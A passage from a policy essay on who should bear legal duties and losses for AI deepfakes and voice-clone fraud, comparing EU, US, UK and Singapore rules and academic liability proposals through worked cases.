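National authorities handle most enforcement, while the EU's AI Office handles some systems, including those built into a very large platform. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers and deployers who sign the Code of Practice can expect authorities to focus on whether they follow it, and an authority may reduce a fine because of it. However, Reed Smith notes that signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The grace period for older systems has only just ended, so there is no enforcement record yet. Even strict enforcement wouldn't return the $50,000, because the fines don't go to the victim.

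### A private person's unmarked deepfake

Suppose a man with no commercial motive uses an open-weight model to make a realistic video of a bombing in Brussels, and posts it on a large social network. It carries no mark and no label. Each party that might have had to add one has a way out:

1. The developer may have had no duty to mark the video. Reed Smith explains that Article 50 covers complete open-source systems but not components, such as a model on its own. If the man downloaded only the model and assembled the rest himself, there may be no provider to hold responsible.
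2. The man has no duty to label it. The AI Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use, and the European Commission gives making deepfakes and spreading them on social media as an example.
3. The network isn't a deployer if it only hosts what others have made. The European Commission "strongly" encourages hosts to preserve marks, but under the AI Act they aren't liable if they don't.

The Commission seems to have changed its mind about whether the man is exempt. Conventus Law reported that the draft guidelines denied the exemption to a person who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still read the exemption more narrowly. Regulators would then have to pursue teenagers over face-swaps of their teachers, but keeping the exemption means the labelling duty misses many of the people who start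 case B.

The Digital Services Act partly fills the gap. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public security, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on deepfakes as one such measure, along with an easy way for users to declare them. This provision also covers fakes made without AI.

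But this is a list of options, and Rijsbosch and colleagues describe labelling as a clear expectation, not a direct legal obligation. The Commission's 2024 election guidance recommends that platforms label deepfakes and keep the labels when users reshare them. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also signed a code of conduct on disinformation that commits them to policies against manipulative uses of AI. A regulator could therefore act against a network that habitually misses deepfakes, as this one might if it labels only about a third of them, but would have much more trouble penalising it for missing this particular video. Platforms below the 45 million threshold don't have these risk duties.

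If a professional breaks the labelling rule, the post may still stay up. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite scholars who doubt that a missing label obliges the platform to remove it. The most visible use of the Digital Services Act against AI fakes so far concerns a platform's own tool. Fontana and colleagues note that the Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 over the risks of building Grok into the network.

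The man in the bombing video case may still have broken a national law against causing a panic, and the network still has to enforce its own terms. The gap concerns the label, which would have reached viewers in time.

### Removal and transparency in the United States

The American Take It Down Act, by contrast, requires platforms to remove each intimate image within 48 hours of a victim's report, rather than to assess risks to society. A failure is easy to prove because the victim has a dated request and can check whether the image is still there. Removal also suits this harm, which doesn't depend on viewers believing the image is real.

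The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of forums where people create them, points out that the Act covers platforms and people who share the images, but not those who request them, promote the tools or teach others to use them. Forum users discussed this gap. The study also warns that removal depends on the FTC alone, which might enforce the duty selectively. A woman whose removal request is ignored by a platform can complain to the FTC, but the Act gives her no right to sue the platform.

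California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the EU's marking duty. It covers companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in their output, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. A breach can cost $5,000 a day, and public lawyers such as the state attorney general can sue for it. A 2025 amendment set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for generators and added duties for others. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance information they find in a file and must not knowingly remove it.

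This platform duty would deal with a failure on which the EU's AI Act only encourages action. It still depends on a mark reaching the platform, so it wouldn't help with the Brussels video. The law also leaves out text, so it wouldn't cover case C.

### Sharing fraud losses in Britain and Singapore

All the laws so far try to stop deception or make it visible. Britain and Singapore have also made rules about who bears the loss when someone is deceived into losing money.

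In Britain, a bank has to refund customers whom a fraudster tricked into sending a payment, normally within five business days and up to £85,000 a claim. It then recovers half from the bank that received the money. Before this scheme began in October 2024, the receiving bank had little financial reason to care if one of its accounts was collecting stolen money. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable to the fraud. The refund doesn't depend on whether AI generated the fraudster's voice, so nobody has to prove that it did.

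The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the scheme, reported that in the first months banks returned more than four-fifths of the money lost in the cases it covered. That is good for victims, but it doesn't show whether banks prevented more fraud. The scheme covers only individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten staff, so most employers with an accounts department would get nothing in case A. It also covers only payments between British accounts, so it would not have helped with payments like Deborah Del Mastro's wires to Mexico or Angie McCaw's cash.

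Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, asks about the parties' duties in a fixed order:

1. If the bank failed in one of its duties, it bears the whole loss. It must, for example, impose a 12-hour wait on risky transactions after someone activates a new security token, send alerts in real time and give customers a way to freeze their accounts at any hour.
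2. If the bank did everything required, the telephone company bears the loss if it failed in its own duties, such as filtering text messages that contain known malicious links.
3. If both did what they should, the customer bears the loss.

The order gives banks a strong reason to keep records, since a bank that can't show it sent an alert may have to pay everything. It also avoids arguments over percentages. The drawback is that a telephone company that failed badly pays nothing if the bank also failed, however small the bank's mistake.

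The framework covers phishing in which a criminal gets someone's login details and makes the payment himself. In case A the clerk makes the payment, so the framework doesn't apply. The table shows what each of these rules would do for her employer.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Starting date | Does the employer in case A get its money back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, marking | Providers | 2 August 2026; 2 December for older systems | No |
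| AI Act, labelling | Professional deployers | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Digital Services Act, systemic risks | Very large platforms and search engines | 2023 | No; the fraud didn't use a platform |
| Take It Down Act, removal | Platforms | 19 May 2026 | No; it covers only intimate images |
| California's transparency law | Large generators, then large platforms | 2 August 2026; 1 January 2027 for platforms | No |
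| British reimbursement | Both banks | 7 October 2024 | Only if it is a very small business |
| Singapore's framework | Banks, then telephone companies | 16 December 2024 | No; the clerk made the payment herself |

An employer could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but it would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, which is hard if the defendant is a cloning service it has never dealt with.

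### Whether a new law changed what people did

The best evidence on the effects of these laws still comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, who found that sexual deepfakes did not decline overall on three websites after the House passed the Take It Down Act. A 4chan board for adult requests received about 3,300 more posts a week than they had forecast. Of the 1,000 discussion-opening posts they read there, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, colleague or classmate.

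Results on another site were mixed. Its "AI-generated" section had about 103 more posts a week than forecast, while its "Fakes" section had roughly as many as expected. "Celebrities" had 65 fewer posts a week than forecast, though that could be chance. The researchers couldn't tell whether users had posted fewer fakes of celebrities or had stopped using the tag.

These data don't show that the law doesn't work, because they end in September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to remove anything. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how people reacted to news of the law, and saw no sign of removals on any of the sites during that period. MrDeepfakes also closed around the same time, and its users went looking for other sites, which could have hidden a deterrent effect on other people.

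The forecasts relied on other sections of the same sites, which the Act may also have affected. At least one site had sections for material copied from paid accounts, and the Act covers authentic intimate images shared without consent as well as deepfakes. If the Act discouraged some of those posts, the forecast for deepfakes would have been too low and the rise would look larger than it was. Better AI tools could also have increased deepfakes that summer without affecting the other sections. With only ten 4chan boards to compare, even the largest departure from a forecast had a one-in-ten chance of being a coincidence.

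Still, a large immediate fall would probably have shown up in the data, and none did. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare this with two 2018 American laws against sex trafficking. Two large advertising sites closed within weeks, but advertisements and visitors increased on foreign sites within months. *It Takes a Forum* similarly found people ready to work around new rules, again before the removal duty began.

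People on anonymous forums are the hardest group for a law to influence because they are difficult to identify and many expect never to face a penalty. A bank, by contrast, has an address, a licence and money that a regulator can take. This may be the strongest practical argument for placing duties on companies, although it leaves open which companies should have them.

### Liability for AI companies

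The negligence rule that Miotti and Wasil propose would cover the whole supply chain, including companies that rent out computing power. They would also make it a crime to create or spread a deepfake. They compare developers with the makers of GPS chips, who must make the chips stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in weapons. For companies that offer models or computing power, their comparison is with banks, which must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions.

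One of their examples is the fake call from Joe Biden that told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the January 2024 primary. They argue that prosecutors could pursue the person behind the call under existing law, but that the law gave the supplier of the voice no reason to change anything. Under their proposal, a supplier that had neglected to monitor its users could also face a lawsuit.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues want to hold AI companies liable under American product liability law, which judges have developed over decades and could apply without new legislation. A product has a *design defect* if it lacks a safety measure that would have been worth its cost. They argue that a generator is defective if someone can use it to make a sexual deepfake of a real person immediately, anonymously and untraceably. A company could avoid liability, even if a victim was still harmed, by making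 such images traceable to their creators and preventing users from depicting identifiable people.

They chose AI companies partly because the alternatives looked worse. Many users are teenagers with no money, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects American platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. They also think a small obstacle would stop most casual users, which fits the Grok episode.

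The argument is weaker for case A, because a small obstacle won't deter a fraudster who expects $50,000. The employer would also need a claim other than product liability, which deals mainly with injuries and damaged property. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses under product liability. The EU's new rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but don't cover such losses either.

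Traceability carries over best. If the cloning service keeps a record of each customer and each recording, the police can start their investigation from those records. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues favour a watermark that identifies the creator, at least for images and videos of real people, but the provider's own records pose less risk to privacy.

In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico propose that creators, software developers and social media platforms share liability for fraud, with platforms contributing to losses alongside financial firms. They point out that Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to use proportionate measures against fraudulent content but doesn't make them directly liable to victims. This gap strengthens their case, because two-thirds of British payment fraud starts online and the banks pay all the refunds. A platform that had to contribute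 would have more reason to turn away a suspicious advertiser. Platform liability wouldn't help in case A, where the fraudster used only a telephone.

Lui and Miglionico would also require developers and platforms to obtain a licence before they deploy such software. Licensing could exclude careless companies early, but it would help little in deciding how to divide a particular loss. It would also be a much heavier burden on a university group that releases a speech model than on Google.

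### Over-blocking, speech and open-weight developers

Liability can make a company too careful as well as more careful. Suppose a cloning service earns $5 from each honest customer and must pay $50,000 whenever a fraudster uses its tool, whatever precautions it took. If it can't tell the customers in some group apart, it makes money from the group only if there are more than 10,000 honest customers for every fraudster:

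10,000 × $5 = $50,000

If there were 5,000 honest customers for every fraudster, the company would do better to refuse everyone, because it would lose $25,000 in sales but avoid $50,000 in liability. But a person with ALS who needed the voice would lose much more than $5, and the company's calculation doesn't include that loss.

A negligence rule reduces this problem, provided the company knows in advance what counts as reasonable care. If a live reading or a document review is enough to avoid liability, the company can do that check and accept the customer. If a court decides only afterwards what the company should have done, its lawyers will probably advise it to refuse doubtful cases. The lists of safeguards in these proposals are therefore at least as important as the liability.

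Protecting legitimate speech raises a similar difficulty. Miotti and Wasil answer that American law already limits copyright infringement and defamation while protecting parody, education and commentary, and that a law on deepfakes could have the same exceptions. But courts apply those exceptions after publication, when they can see the whole work and its audience, while a safeguard in a model applies before the work exists. A satirist whose video would be protected in court might therefore still find no tool that will make it.

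Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues are more cautious about political deepfakes. They accept that product liability may not cover them, because the American constitution strongly protects political speech and no particular person suffers the "harm to democracy". They hope that safeguards against sexual images will also make political fakes easier to trace. That might help with a video made with a hosted service, but it wouldn't affect a propagandist using an open-weight model.

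Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that open-weight developers could meet their duty by releasing the code under a licence that forbids anyone to remove the safeguards. Anyone who removed them could then be liable instead of the developer. This would be fair to developers, but it wouldn't do much to protect the clerk, since a fraudster who ignores the criminal law will ignore a software licence too. It would, however, discourage companies from openly selling a version without the safeguards.

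Miotti and Wasil go further and propose that malicious users should have no way to get deepfake tools except through services that monitor them. Since a public download can't be limited to honest people, this would rule out most open releases of capable voice and video models. Researchers, small firms and people who want to keep their recordings on their own computers would lose those releases, while copies of existing models would still circulate. I would want better evidence that fraudsters depend on new open models before accepting those losses.

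### Who does what in case A

The following division is a proposal, not a description of current law. Each party would have a duty over something it controls and would keep a record that others can check.

| Party | Duty | Record that proves it | Who pays if it wasn't done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Not to deceive | Call recording, account and payment records | The fraudster repays everything, if anyone finds him |
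| Cloning service | Check that the speaker agreed; keep logs | Consent recording or documents; log of the clone | The service, if its tool made the voice |
| Open-weight developer | Test for misuse and include safeguards before release | Test results, release notes and licence | The developer, if it skipped them; whoever removed the safeguards, if they supplied the tool |
| Telephone company | Authenticate the number; never show a failed check as "verified" | Log of the signature check | The company, if the clerk saw a false "verified" sign |
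| Employer | Require call-backs and a second approver; support clerks who delay a payment | Written rule, call log, both approvals | The employer |
| Clerk | Follow the rule | The same call log | The employer, unless she took part in the fraud |
| Employer's bank | Check that the name matches the account; hold payments that look suspicious | Time and content of each warning or hold | The bank |
| Fraudster's bank | Verify the account holder; freeze the money once someone reports the fraud | Identity documents; times of the report and the freeze | The bank |

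One simple rule is then to split the $50,000 loss equally among the parties who failed in a duty that could have prevented it. If the employer had no call-back rule and everyone else met their duties, the employer bears the full $50,000. If the fraudster's bank also opened his account without checking his identity, the employer and the bank each bear $25,000.

Suppose the cloning service had skipped its consent check too. The employer would first have to show that this service made the voice, which may be possible if the employer recorded the call and a watermark survived, or if the service finds the clone in its logs. An equal three-way split would then make the service's share about $16,700. But the service could reply that the fraudster would have gone elsewhere. If 70% of refused fraudsters switch successfully, as in the earlier illustration, a check would have had only a 30% chance of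 preventing the fraud. A court could cap the service's share at 30% of the loss, or $15,000, and leave the employer and the bank with $17,500 each. The 70% is a guess, so the parties would dispute it.

Sometimes everybody does what they should and the fraud still succeeds, perhaps because a criminal has taken over the manager's phone number and deceived the supplier as well. The employer then bears the loss, which it can insure against. Making the bank pay would give the bank a reason to hold up more legitimate payments without showing it how to improve.

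When the victim is a household, the bank should instead refund the money first, up to a limit, and then use the records to recover shares from the other companies. McCaw, for example, had no call log, no second approver and no lawyer to find out which of several companies had failed. The bank can recover those shares at lower cost than she can, and she doesn't have to wait for her money while the companies argue.
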